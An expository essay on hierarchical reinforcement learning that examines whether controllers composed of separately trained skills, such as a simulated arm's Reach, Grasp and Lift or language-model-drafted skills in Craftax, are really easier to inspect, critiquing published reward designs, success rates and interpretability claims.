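# Building Learned Controllers from Separately Trained Skills so that Each Part Can Be Inspected

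## What it means to build a controller out of skills

A controller is the part of a machine that determines, many times a second, what the machine does next. In robotics it is often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions, each action receives a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the network to increase the total score. Such a controller can perform well but be hard to inspect, because its behaviour depends on many thousands of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a step of the task. One remedy is to train several networks, each for a named piece of the work, and add a component that chooses among them, in the hope that a person can then check the pieces one at a time.

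### The parts

A robot arm that has to pick up a cube is enough to introduce the terms. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, built one in simulation. At every time step their controller receives the state of the scene: the position and orientation of the gripper, the position and speed of its fingers, and the position and orientation of the cube. It returns an action, a list of seven numbers that move, turn, open or close the gripper. The policy is the function that maps what the controller observes to what it does, and here that function is a neural network. The reward is the score for a single step. Training looks for a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards large, with later rewards counting for less:

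$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Nouri and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

The obvious approach is to train one policy, called a flat policy, on the whole task. An observer may well see it reach, grasp and lift in that order, but no part of the network is designated for grasping.

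A skill is a policy for one subtask, together with a statement of where it may start and when it has finished. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) calls this an "option" and gives the definition that most of the field still uses. An option consists of a policy $\pi$, an initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ of states in which the option may start, and a termination condition $\beta$, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state. In one of the paper's examples, opening a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The option may start only where there is a door, and it stops once the door is open.

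A skill has an entry set, a policy and an exit set. Nouri and colleagues use a simple termination function $\beta$, which is 1 inside the exit set and 0 everywhere else. Their arm has three skills.

| Skill | Entry set | Exit set | What fixed rules control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Starting positions of the task | Gripper less than 4 cm from the cube | Gripper stays open and does not rotate |
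| Grasp | States in which Reach succeeded | Both finger pads touch the cube, which has risen more than 5 mm | Closing the fingers, and the first small lift |
| Lift | States in which Grasp succeeded | Cube at a height of 10 cm | Gripper stays closed |

The remaining part is the selector, which chooses which skill acts now. It is also called the high-level policy, the meta-policy or the policy over options. A selector can be a neural network, a planning program or a plain list. The arm's selector is a list with Reach first, then Grasp, then Lift. While a skill runs, a monitor checks whether the state has entered that skill's exit set. When it has, control passes to the next skill. This moment is called the hand-over.

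Sutton and colleagues point out that even if each skill looks only at the current state, the behaviour of the whole controller also depends on which skill is running. For example, when an open gripper is 5 cm from the cube, the rules forbid it to turn if Reach is active, but it may turn if Grasp is active. A record of camera images and movements is therefore incomplete without a record of the active skill, which is very easy to keep.

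### What an inspector may want to know

Suppose the arm has stopped above the cube and is slowly turning its wrist. An inspector may ask why Grasp is active rather than Reach or Lift, what the designers trained Grasp to achieve, or how the Grasp network turns this observation into this turn of the wrist. People lump these questions together as "transparency", but the answers are found in different places.

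The selector determines why Grasp is active. If the selector is a fixed list, the complete explanation is that Reach met its exit condition and Grasp comes next. If the selector is a neural network, the log still shows which skill is active, but the reason for the choice is in another set of weights.

The reward function and the exit set, which people wrote before training began, show what the designers wanted from Grasp. Nouri and colleagues reward Grasp for new progress in bringing the gripper close to the cube and lining it up, with a bonus of 1 for alignment and 10 for a successful grasp. An inspector can read the reward function without running anything, but it describes what training pushed towards, and the learned behaviour can differ. An earlier version of their lifting reward rewarded the height of the cube itself, and the skill learned to hover at an intermediate height and collect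 the reward step after step without finishing the lift.

Dividing the controller into skills does not directly help explain how the network's weights produce the turn of the wrist. Each skill in the arm is a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, and there are 65,536 connections between those two layers alone.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers introduced hierarchy into reinforcement learning to make learning faster. Researchers in classical planning had worked with extended courses of action since the early 1970s, and a first group of hierarchical learning methods appeared in 1992 and 1993. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) explains the motive. In a flat method, information about a reward at the end of the task has to travel back along the whole path to the start, so learning is slow when the path is long.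 MAXQ divides the path into subtasks. The programmer defines each subtask by a completion condition and a local reward, and the algorithm learns the policies. In Dietterich's experiments, this was much faster than the flat method, provided that each subtask ignored the parts of the state that did not concern it. Dietterich also notes that the hierarchy restricts which policies the algorithm can find, so a badly chosen hierarchy gives a worse policy than the task allows.

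Sutton and colleagues were also interested in speed. Earlier theory had treated extended actions as indivisible units, but they wrote that options are "no longer black boxes" and can be examined and changed. In the methods they go on to describe, a learning algorithm does this by interrupting an option before it has finished, learning about several options from one fragment of experience, and improving an option towards a subgoal. They did not address whether a person could follow what an option does.

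The claim that people benefit came later, and was secondary at first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks*, Gudimella, Story and colleagues (2017) at the company Bonsai trained a simulated arm to stack one block on another. Their main result was a 45-fold reduction in the interactions needed to learn the task, not counting the millions of samples used to train the individual skills. They gave explainability only a few sentences. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a long overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, lists interpretability as a benefit, but of a different kind from faster learning, and warns that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour.

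*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, 12 of which are concerned with interpretability. Saulières notes that the approach was "not originally designed to explain a policy" and does not claim to cover hierarchical reinforcement learning as a whole, so 12 out of 20 does not estimate the share in the wider field, which is surely much lower. Four of the 12 attach symbolic labels or plain-language descriptions to the policies. Another three use a planning program to compose the top level from symbolic actions, with a learned policy beneath each action. The readable parts of these seven works are mostly names and plans.

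Saulières classes all of this as intrinsic interpretability. A policy is intrinsically interpretable if its designers gave it a form that a person can understand, such as a set of rules. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a policy whose designers did not consider whether people could understand it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes a similar distinction between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from it, but adds that the distinction is not absolute. A controller built from separately trained skills is intrinsically interpretable in its division into parts, since that division exists before any training, but the inside of each neural skill is no more intrinsically interpretable than a flat policy.

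### Five claims for transparency

The case for building controllers this way rests on five claims. They are often made together, but a controller can satisfy some and fail others.

1. A skill's name tells us its function. Klissarov and colleagues contrast the forces at a robot's joints, which hardly anyone can interpret, with a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". The name comes from a designer, however, and the behaviour from training. Even in the tidy case of the arm the fit is loose: the Grasp network learns to line up the gripper, a script closes the fingers, and the first few millimetres of lifting happen under the name of Grasp.

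2. A skill can be tested alone. The entry set fixes where a test should start and the exit set fixes what counts as a pass, so an engineer can measure Lift without waiting for Reach and Grasp to work. Gudimella and colleagues ran their skills individually in this way. The test is informative only if its starting states resemble the ones that the previous skill really leaves behind.

3. A failure can be traced to one skill. Nouri and colleagues, for example, record every failed attempt against the skill that failed. But suppose Grasp ends with the cube held near one edge, which satisfies its exit condition, and Lift then drops it. The log will blame Lift.

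4. The choice of skill can be read. Gudimella and colleagues argue that seeing which skills the selector activates gives more insight than seeing the low-level action at each time step. That seems right as far as it goes. Their own selectors are neural networks, so an observer can read the choice and not the grounds for it.

5. One skill can be replaced without touching the rest. Here the model is the software library, whose modules programmers can debug and update locally. Gudimella and colleagues say that one can swap a hand-written controller for a learned one and change nothing else in the network. A few paragraphs later they concede that the starting conditions of one skill may depend on where the previous skill ends, in which case someone has to coordinate the two.

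### Several small black boxes

The simplest objection is that dividing a black box into pieces produces several black boxes. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) makes this objection in a figure caption: "Hierarchical RL remains a black box and typically produces entangled skills." Entangled skills have overlapping functions, so no short description fits any one of them. Gudimella and colleagues, who support the approach, also call each of their skills a black box, but they consider this an advantage because the selector can use a skill without depending on how it works.

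Each skill network can be as large as a single flat policy. Nouri and colleagues gave their flat policy two hidden layers of 256 units, the same as each of the three skills, so anyone trying to understand the arm's controller weight by weight would have about three times as much to read after the division. The objection is correct that dividing a controller into skills doesn't explain how a network turns observations into actions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) mentions hierarchical skills among the attempts to solve that problem, but reports no general method that both performed well and made a deep reinforcement learning agent's actions or intent transparent.

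Removing the neural networks does not necessarily make a controller easy to inspect either. The appendix to *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* prints a policy for a ball game as nested conditions that compare positions, or differences between positions, with numbers and end in "left", "right" or "do nothing". Each line is clear, but the paper objects that the whole policy is so long that people have trouble following it. It proposes a short, readable policy on top of a hierarchy instead. Its objection to hierarchies is therefore limited to those whose upper level nobody can read, and perhaps those whose skills have no distinct job. Skills with their own reward and exit set seem less open to the criticism of entanglement than skills that emerge together from one training run, though a separate reward does not rule entanglement out.

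The objection leaves out how much an inspector can establish about a box from its connections. In the stacking task, Gudimella and colleagues did not give the skill that orients the hand the position of the second block, so that skill cannot be responding to the second block. The Reach skill of Nouri and colleagues cannot close the gripper, whatever its network computes, because a fixed rule holds the gripper open. An inspector could draw neither conclusion about a flat policy that receives the whole state and controls all seven numbers.

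## Who decides what the skills are

Someone has to choose a skill's entry set, exit set and reward before it can be trained. These choices also fix the names an inspector later reads in the log. In 2017, engineers and annotators made these choices. In much of the work published in 2026, a language model writes the first draft, though Nouri and colleagues still defined their arm's three skills by hand.

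### An engineer draws the boundaries

Gudimella and colleagues called each named piece of a controller a concept and arranged the concepts in a tree, the "concept network" of their title. The leaves are skills, and each skill is either a trained network or a hand-written controller. Selectors sit above the leaves and learn which of the concepts below them should act. A selector can have other selectors below it, so a large subtask can have its own small tree.

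In their main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a rectangular prism and set it on a cube. The engineers divided this task into five parts. The arm learned three of them, which were orienting its hand, lifting the prism and stacking it, and scripts handled the other two. For each learned skill, somebody had to design a reward and decide which measurements the network would receive.

The engineers changed the boundaries between skills during the work. They could not train grasping as a single skill, so they split it again. This was sensible, but it means the list of skills partly reflects what the algorithm could learn, not only how a person would describe the job.

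The claimed 45-fold saving comes from dividing one million by 22,000. The 22,000 is the number of samples the selector needed to learn the order of the skills, once the skills existed. The million comes from Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), who trained a single policy to stack one Lego brick on another in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. The 22,000 excludes the two to three million samples needed for each of the orienting and stacking skills. Including them brings the concept network's total to at least four million, four times the baseline, even without the lifting skill. Gudimella and colleagues also omitted a lifting run that had not converged after 7.5 million samples.

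The baseline also has a hidden requirement. Popov and colleagues needed only a million samples when they started the practice trials from states along already successful attempts. Starting from scratch, they needed just under 10 million. So these numbers don't make clear whether dividing the task saved any training. They do support the narrower claim that learning to put skills in order takes little training if the skills already exist. That matters to someone who wants to use the same skills for many tasks.

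Seven people at Bonsai wrote the concept network paper, so the company was testing its own product, and only in simulation. In *concepts in deep learning networks*, a post to a robot-learning mailing list, Gopalan (2017) complained that the paper cited only the early work on options.

### People supply the words

In *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) named every task with a verb and a colour. Their agent moved around rooms in the video game Minecraft that contained blocks of six colours. "Find blue" meant walking up to a blue block, "get blue" meant picking it up, "put blue" meant putting it down, and "stack blue" meant stacking two blue blocks. The four verbs and six colours made 24 tasks. The researchers also fixed the order in which the agent learned the verbs: find, get, put, then stack.

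At each stage after "find", the agent trains a new policy that can call on the policy from the stage before. At every step a switch $e_t$ takes the value 0 or 1, and the agent draws its action $a_t$ as follows:

$$a_t \sim \pi_{k-1}(a_t \mid s_t, g'_t)^{\,1-e_t}\;\pi_k^{\text{aug}}(a_t \mid s_t, g)^{\,e_t}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $g$ is the agent's task, and $g'_t$ is a two-word instruction to the older policy $\pi_{k-1}$. The exponents select between two cases. If $e_t = 0$, the new policy issues an instruction such as "find blue" and the older policy carries it out. If $e_t = 1$, an additional network $\pi_k^{\text{aug}}$, the "augmented" policy, directly picks a movement such as "turn left". In one example, the top-level plan for "stack blue" is "get blue", "find blue", "put blue".

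Shu and colleagues conclude that the agent "can always provide a human-interpretable description of its choices", because it can reach earlier skills only through their descriptions. A survey, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), repeats the argument and calls the method inherently interpretable. The argument holds when $e_t = 0$, but when $e_t = 1$ the augmented policy acts and the agent calls no named skill. When the agent first learns "get", for example, the only skill it can call is "find", so the step that "get" adds, picking up the block, has to come from the augmented policy. This matters little in this game, because the movements have names such as "pick up", but on a robot arm whose action is a list of seven numbers, an inspector would see only the numbers.

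The agent starts without knowing what the words mean. It learns each verb from a reward of 1, which it receives when it reaches the goal of that task. If an instruction is impossible, such as finding a colour that is not in the room, the agent receives a reward of -0.5 and the attempt ends. Tasks share words, so "blue" is the same input in "find blue" and "get blue", and this seems to have helped. When Shu and colleagues trained "get" in rooms with a single block and then tested it in rooms with several, the hierarchical policy picked up the right block 94% of the time, compared with 29% for a flat policy.

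In the small rooms used for training, "find" succeeded in 99.5% of attempts. When the experimenters removed the wall between two rooms, it succeeded in 72.3%, while the flat policy fell further, to 51.5%. In the bigger room, "find blue" still accurately recorded what the agent was trying to do, but it was a poor guide to whether the agent would succeed. Some failures were visible in the plans, where the agent sometimes called "find" twice in a row because the first call had not finished the job.

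Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) had asked much less of people in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*. A policy sketch is an ordered list of subtask names, with no reward, entry set or exit set for any of them. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives examples from the paper's crafting game, where the sketch for making planks might be "get wood, use workbench" and the sketch for making sticks "get wood, use toolshed". The training program creates one network for each name and runs the networks in the listed order. Each network has an extra action, STOP, that passes control to the next. The game gives a reward only when the planks or sticks are finished.

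The learning algorithm treats "get wood" only as an identifier. Replacing it with "b1" in every sketch would not change the training. What the network behind the name learns to do depends on where the name appears in the sketches, and on the same network having to be useful for making both planks and sticks.

This was enough for good performance in the crafting game, where the networks trained from sketches completed 89% of tasks, against 44% to 49% for three alternatives, including an algorithm that finds its own skills during training. Andreas and colleagues then held back two four-step tasks and ran the networks in the order given by the new sketches, with no further training. The networks completed 77%. Andreas and colleagues take this as a sign that each network had learned the behaviour its name suggests.

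That is a reasonable inference for a name that appears in many different sketches, but two held-out tasks are weak evidence for the whole vocabulary. Suppose that "get grass" always comes just before "use workbench". The "get grass" network could stop after picking up the grass, or it could carry the grass to the workbench and then stop. The whole task earns the same reward either way, so the reward does not train the networks to divide the work as their names suggest.

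### A language model drafts the list

A skill's name starts to matter when a system uses a language model, because the model can turn the name into conditions and code. MaestroMotif, a 2025 system for the game NetHack, took five skills that people had described in ordinary language and used a language model's judgements to train a reward for each. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had the language model propose the skills as well.

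They tested their system on Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and on a simpler version called Craftax-Classic. Collecting a diamond takes a chain of more than ten steps. The language model, GPT-5, reads a tutorial for the game and lists skills, each with preconditions, which serve as the entry set, and effects, some of which serve as the exit set. "Make iron pickaxe", for example, requires a table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe, two pieces of wood, one of iron and one of coal. Its effects are that the agent gains an iron pickaxe and loses one piece of each material.

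A filter then discards any skill whose preconditions can't be met and any skill that adds nothing new. The language model writes a short program for each remaining skill that detects success and calculates the reward. A planning program works out which skills have to come first, and reinforcement learning trains a network for the next skill.

The language model can also revise its description of a new skill. Once the skill starts to succeed, the model receives records of ten successful attempts and compares them with the description. If it changes the description, the system discards the partly trained network and restarts training. Zabounidis and colleagues give the model the whole record of each attempt because the start and end alone can mislead. Suppose a recipe needs three pieces of iron and the plan supplies two. The agent will sometimes find a third piece along the way and succeed.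 If the model saw only the start and end, two pieces would seem to be enough.

For the diamond task, the language model proposed 12 skills, of which eight passed the filter. Three amounts were then corrected, because the original list had the agent gather 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and three of iron before going for the diamond, when nine, five and one were enough. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute the overestimates to the model's knowledge of Minecraft, where an iron pickaxe takes more material. Their prompt probably contributed too, since in it they asked for estimates "leaning slightly higher for a safe margin".

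The table gives success rates in per cent after a billion frames of training. "Save points" are stored game states that let the agent practise a new skill without replaying all the earlier ones.

| Task | Full system | Without save points | Without save points or corrections | Best flat policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat Plant | 91.7 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 55.3 |
| Collect Diamond | 88.2 | 88.2 | 67.3 | 46.9 |
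| Enter Dungeon | 58.4 | 58.9 | 22.9 | 96.5 |
| Unlock Gnomish Ladder | 35.0 | 11.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Enter Gnomish Mines | 9.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Even the uncorrected list beat every flat policy at collecting diamonds, so a rough division can help, though the list was useless for eating a plant. Zabounidis and colleagues say that removing the corrections cuts success in the Gnomish Mines from 9% to 0%, but that comparison also removes the save points, and removing those alone cuts the rate to 1.3%.

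The flat policies earned rewards for every achievement in the game, including making swords, which don't help get a diamond, while the divided system earned rewards only for what its goal required. When Zabounidis and colleagues put all the skills into one shared network and rewarded one subtask at a time, that network still beat the standard flat policy. Some of the divided system's gain over flat policies therefore comes from the order of the rewards, not from having separate parts.

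Zabounidis and colleagues tested how much a correct description matters by changing the recipe for an iron pickaxe from one piece of iron to two. Success at collecting diamonds fell from 88.1% to 5.4%, then rose to 86.1% once the language model could look at the new attempts and correct the amount. However, this correction only changed a number. For corrections, they prompt the language model to fix factual errors and to keep a tool on the list unless the record proves it unnecessary. They leave open whether their method could repair a list that had the wrong kinds of items, in a world that doesn't resemble Minecraft.

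Other systems from 2026 limit the language model in different ways. *StructRL* (2026) gives it only a kitchen task's command and a few permitted phrases, such as "grasp" or "open" followed by an object, and requires each subtask to be a physically checkable event. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) asks for a verb and a noun, much like the two-word names of 2017, but uses this fixed pattern to help the trained policy generalise. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) has the language model propose several ways to divide the same task, trains an agent on each, and keeps the one with the highest average return.

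People now write prompts and vocabularies instead of lists of skills. This is much less work, and Zabounidis and colleagues paid only $2.83 for all the language-model calls in their experiments. But choosing a division into skills by its return, as *Skill-Latent Rewards* does, doesn't ensure that the division is easy to follow, and the one that trains best may seem odd to a person.

### What a name leaves out

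Zabounidis and colleagues describe several skills in enough detail to compare the name with what training produced.

In the skill named "Eat Plant", the agent spends most of its time on something other than eating the plant. A plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, episodes last about 750 steps on average, and the agent must sleep, eat and drink to stay alive while it waits. The game's tutorial did not mention the wait, and the language model did not predict it. A reader could not tell from the skill's name and exit condition what the network mostly does.

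The skill "Collect Iron" ends when the agent has iron. During training, rewards from later skills flow back to earlier ones, so an agent that grabs the ore and then dies beside a monster does badly. The skill therefore learns not to rush towards ore when that would leave the agent weak and next to an enemy. This useful habit is missing from the skill's description. It arises because earlier skills keep changing while later ones train, so it comes from the whole chain rather than from the skill's own reward.

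The plan for the dungeon left out fighting, but it would have looked complete to a reader because every item on it was correct. The agent could reach the entrance without fighting zombies or skeletons, so fighting never appeared as a requirement in successful attempts. The flat policies were rewarded for fighting and became good at it along the way. Zabounidis and colleagues think this is why up to 96.5% of the flat policies' attempts succeeded, compared with 58.4% for the divided system.

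Checking whether each skill has done what it is named for could catch such gaps, but the check can itself be wrong. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026), a language model lists the subgoals for a robot, and a second model estimates the robot's progress from camera images. The second model sometimes gives a high estimate when the robot has not made that progress. Because the reward depends on the highest estimate so far, one false estimate also removes the reward for real progress afterwards. The paper corrects the estimates before using them, and uses them only in the first stage of training.

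A skill's name indicates which reward or which place in a list its network was trained with, and this narrows down what the skill might do. A person still has to watch the network to learn what it does between its entry and its exit.

### Tasks that do not split

Some tasks have no good boundary between skills, unlike the earlier examples, where the boundaries were roughly right but the description left something out. For a two-legged robot taking a cup from a high shelf, the obvious skills are Balance and Reach. But the selector runs one skill at a time, and the robot has to balance while it reaches.

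Balance has no exit set because the robot never finishes balancing. Suppose the selector runs Balance until the robot stands still, then switches to Reach. As the arm stretches out, the robot's weight shifts forward, and the robot falls because no skill is adjusting its ankles and hips. Switching quickly between the two skills does not solve this, because the right hip movement depends on what the arm is doing at that moment.

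The designer has a few options, each of which makes the controller somewhat less transparent. She can add "stay upright" to the reward for Reach. The robot may then succeed, but the name describes only half of what the network does, and every other skill has to learn to balance too. She can let one network control the legs while another controls the arm. This divides the controller by joints instead of by time, and testing the legs alone reveals little unless the arm moves as it will in real use. Or she can train a single skill called Reach While Standing, which is accurately named but is a larger black box.

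Craftax has the same problem with hunger, thirst and tiredness, and Zabounidis and colleagues chose the equivalent of adding "stay upright" to Reach. In their prompt, they tell the language model not to list drinking or sleeping as a step that must come first, because such a step would run only once and the agent needs to drink and sleep throughout. Each skill therefore has to learn to keep the agent alive. An inspector who wanted to know how the agent survives would have to look in every skill, because no separate skill covers survival.

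A milder version of the problem arises when skills must run in a fixed order. To enter the Gnomish Mines, the agent must kill eight orcs and find the entrance. It could look for the entrance while it fights, but Zabounidis and colleagues fix the order of the skills, so it starts looking only after the eighth orc is dead. *StructRL* instead groups subtasks into stages and allows any order within a stage.

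Two subtasks can have a clear boundary and still depend on each other. A designer can separate grasping from stacking, for example, but Popov and colleagues point out that the arm can stack a brick only if it has picked the brick up in a sensible way.

It would help to know in advance how much a task gains from division. Terzolo, Sinha and Sacha (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, offer some indirect evidence from language-model agents. They gave the agent credit for each subtask on a fixed list, instead of the usual single score for the whole attempt, but did not train separate skills. This added 11.5 percentage points on ScienceWorld and 9.8 on FrozenLake, whose subtasks differ a lot from one another. On HotpotQA and DeepResearch, where the subtasks differ less, the gain was within the noise. Measurements taken during training had already indicated that those two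 had little to gain. A designer could use such measurements to drop a division that isn't helping, but only after writing the list and starting training.

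## Training and testing each skill on its own

Once the designers have a list of skills, they can train them one at a time. For each skill, they write a reward, choose the states in which practice attempts start, and train the network until it succeeds often enough. They then freeze the network's weights and test it from many starting states. Nouri and colleagues did this for all three of the arm's skills and published enough detail for readers to check what an inspector gets from each step.

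### The rewards

The reward for Reach is the simplest:

$$r_{\text{reach}} = -d + \mathbb{1}[d < 0.04]$$

Here $d$ is the distance in metres between the gripper and the cube, and the term in brackets is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At every step, the arm loses a little reward for being far from the cube, and it gains 1 when it comes within 4 cm. The formula has no term for the direction of approach, so a gripper that arrives beside the cube gets the same reward as one that arrives above it. An inspector has to watch Reach run to find out which side it usually approaches from.

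The reward for Grasp has more parts:

$$r_{\text{grasp}} = q\,\Delta(\sigma) + \mathbb{1}[\text{aligned}] + 10\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{grasp success}] - 0.02$$

The score $\sigma$ combines closeness and alignment:

$$\sigma = \text{clip}\!\left(1 - \frac{d}{0.08},\,0,\,1\right)\times(0.3\,c_a + 0.7\,c_f)$$

The "clip" keeps the closeness term between 0 and 1. The number $c_a$ is the cosine of the angle between the direction the gripper points and the direction to the cube, and $c_f$ is the cosine of the angle between the direction the fingers close and the perpendicular to the nearest face of the cube. Both equal 1 when the alignment is perfect. $\Delta$ is the improvement over the best score so far in the same attempt, so moving back and forth earns no reward. The gripper counts as aligned once it is within 2.5 cm of the cube and $c_a$ is above 0.5. From then on, $q$ is 0 instead of 1, and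 further progress in alignment adds no reward by itself.

The script that closes the fingers runs only when $c_f$ is also above 0.7, so any success rate for Grasp measures the network and the script together.

These thresholds are looser than the word "aligned" suggests. A $c_a$ of 0.5 lets the gripper point up to 60 degrees away from the cube. If the gripper points straight down at a cube lying flat, the fingers are never more than 45 degrees off the nearest face. The cosine of that angle is then at least 0.707, so the condition on $c_f$ holds however the wrist is turned, and only a tilted gripper can fail it. An inspector can work this out by hand before anyone trains a network.

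The reward for Lift pays for new height:

$$r_{\text{lift}} = 500\,\Delta(z)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{contact}] + 5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{lift success}]$$

where $z$ is the height of the cube in metres. Raising the cube by 10 cm earns about 50, ten times the bonus for finishing. The target starts at 3 cm and moves to 5 cm and then 10 cm, each time after 80% of the last 100 practice attempts have succeeded.

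Separate rewards also make it possible to penalize only the component responsible for a mistake. Microsoft Research's *Decomposing tasks like humans* gives the example of a walker with one component for choosing the route and another for avoiding obstacles. If the walker hits something, only the obstacle component loses reward. These components act at the same time, unlike the arm's skills, but the same principle applies to both.

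In the same post, researchers trained two networks to play Catch, a game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. One network requests a rough position and the other moves the paddle. The second network earns a reward for catching the ball and another for following the request. When the reward for following was 0, the paddle arrived too late. At 0.1 it caught the ball every time, and at 2.0 it tended to overshoot. The formula is otherwise the same in all three cases, so a reader would have to run the game to find out which number works.

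### Start states, the stopping rule and freezing

Nouri and colleagues trained Reach from the task's ordinary starting positions. They then ran it 500 times and saved the complete simulator state at the moment of each success. They trained Grasp from states drawn at random from this pool, and Lift from a similar pool of states saved when Grasp succeeded.

Entry sets are often described only in words, such as "states in which Reach succeeded", but this one is also stored as a file containing the pool of saved states. An inspector can plot the gripper positions in the file to see whether Reach usually arrives from above, which its reward does not specify. The pool depends on the Reach network that produced it, so anyone who retrains Reach should collect the pool again. Loading a saved state also requires a simulator; on a real robot, someone would have to put the cube between the fingers. Even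 in simulation, Nouri and colleagues had to reset the arm controller's internal target after loading a state, because otherwise the arm could jolt on the first step and destabilise training.

Every 5,000 steps, the researchers test the skill in 30 attempts with random exploration switched off. Training ends when the skill reaches a success rate of 0.95, which requires at least 29 successes, in three tests in a row.

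The rule gives an inspector a pass mark and a record of when the skill met it, but 30 attempts is a small test. A skill with a true success rate of 0.90 would score 29 or 30 about 18% of the time, and a long training run gives it many chances to do so three times in a row. The later standalone tests are a reason for some caution, since Grasp averaged 0.940, slightly below the pass mark, and one of the Reach networks scored only 0.800.

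Freezing a trained skill keeps its test results valid. If Reach kept changing while Lift trained, as the earlier skills do in the system of Zabounidis and colleagues, an earlier test of Reach would describe an outdated version of the network. Freezing the weights alone is not enough, because the program uses running averages to rescale the observations it gives the arm's networks. If those averages drift, the same weights produce different movements. When Nouri and colleagues reused their skills for a new task, they froze the averages as well.

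### From the parts to the chain

Nouri and colleagues trained the whole set of skills 15 times, each time from a different random seed, and tested each set on the same 30 cube placements, for a total of 450 attempts at the full task. The table gives success rates as fractions.

| | Training steps | Standalone success | In-chain success | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 132,000 | 0.978 | 0.956 | 20 |
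| Grasp | 47,000 | 0.940 | 0.912 | 38 |
| Lift | 16,000 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 6 |
| Whole chain | 195,000 | | 0.858 | 64 |
| Flat policy | 292,000 | | 0.914 | |

Each in-chain rate counts only the attempts that got as far as that skill. Grasp, for example, succeeded in 392 of the 430 attempts that got past Reach. The three in-chain rates therefore multiply to 0.858 by definition, which is not evidence that the skills fit together well.

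The standalone rates are more informative because they could have predicted something else. If each skill did as well in the chain as it did alone, and failures were independent, the chain would succeed at a rate of

$$0.978 \times 0.940 \times 0.987 \approx 0.907$$

The actual rate was about five percentage points lower than predicted. No skill runs before Reach, so hand-overs cannot explain its drop from 0.978 to 0.956, which can only come from chance or from differences between the sets of cube placements. Using 0.956 for Reach in the calculation lowers the prediction to 0.887, so about two of the five points are unrelated to hand-overs.

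The remaining three points may not either. The 95% confidence interval for Grasp's standalone rate extends 0.031 on either side, which is more than its drop of 0.028. Nouri and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with limited additional loss at the hand-overs, which seems fair. But their training method makes a small loss likely. The standalone tests of Grasp and Lift start from states in which the previous skill succeeded, so they already include much of what the chain will do. Skills trained from invented start states could show a far larger gap, and researchers have developed several methods for repairing hand-overs when that happens.

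Grasp accounts for 38 of the 64 failures, so it is the obvious place for an engineer to start improving the arm, although a bad grasp can still count as a failure of Lift. The published count does not separate the 38 into failures to line up and failures that happened after the script had closed the fingers.

An engineer can also use the records to identify a particular network to retrain. In one of the two weakest chains, Reach succeeded in 0.733 of attempts, and it had succeeded in only 0.800 when tested alone. In the other, Grasp succeeded in 0.700 of the attempts that got that far. With a flat policy that fails a quarter of the time, she can see from a video that the arm missed the cube, but she has no separate reaching or grasping network to retrain.

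On the arm, this came with a lower success rate. The flat policy averaged 0.914 over 15 training runs, even though one run scored 0. The other 14 must have averaged about 0.98, so flat training did much better than the chain when it worked. The chain was more predictable, and its worst set of skills still scored 0.667.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the task, because the flat policy also had a different reward, controlled all seven numbers of the action, and had no script to close the fingers. The 292,000-step figure also excludes the run that didn't meet the stopping rule within a million steps.

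### Using frozen skills for something else

In a further test, Nouri and colleagues kept Reach, Grasp and Lift frozen and trained one new skill, Place, which sets the cube on top of a second cube. Its reward uses a target height that stays 5 cm above the final position until the two cubes are nearly in line, then falls. Unlike the formula for Reach, this one shows the reader that the skill should come down from above.

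The full stacking task succeeded in 322 of 450 attempts, a rate of 0.716. The three old skills finished their part in 385 attempts, almost the same as before, and Place finished 322 of those. Of the 128 failures, 63 occurred in Place, 40 in Grasp, 15 in Reach and 10 in Lift. Most of the attempts that failed in Place ran out of time.

The old skills did about as well in the stacking test as they had before, but this test allowed retries. An arm that ran out of time could try again, and a failed Grasp went back to Reach. These extra chances should have improved the results somewhat, so the skills may have worked less well on the new task, with the retries making up for the loss. The old skills also get no input about the second cube, so they can't avoid it.

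Their navigation experiment reused skills more heavily. An agent has to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms, with one doorway between each pair of neighbouring rooms. The GoTo skill walks to a given cell in the current room, and the CrossDoor skill steps through a doorway. Each took about 50,000 steps to train. On ten unseen layouts, an agent using the two skills reached the goal 55.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a flat policy trained for 500,000 steps.

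However, the two-skill controller followed a route that a person had written for each layout, while the flat policy had to find its own. The flat policy succeeded only when the goal was in the room where it started, and giving it the coordinates of the doorways made no significant difference. Nouri and colleagues suggest testing a flat policy with the same subgoals and intermediate rewards. Until someone does that, it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from having two skills and how much comes from being given the route.

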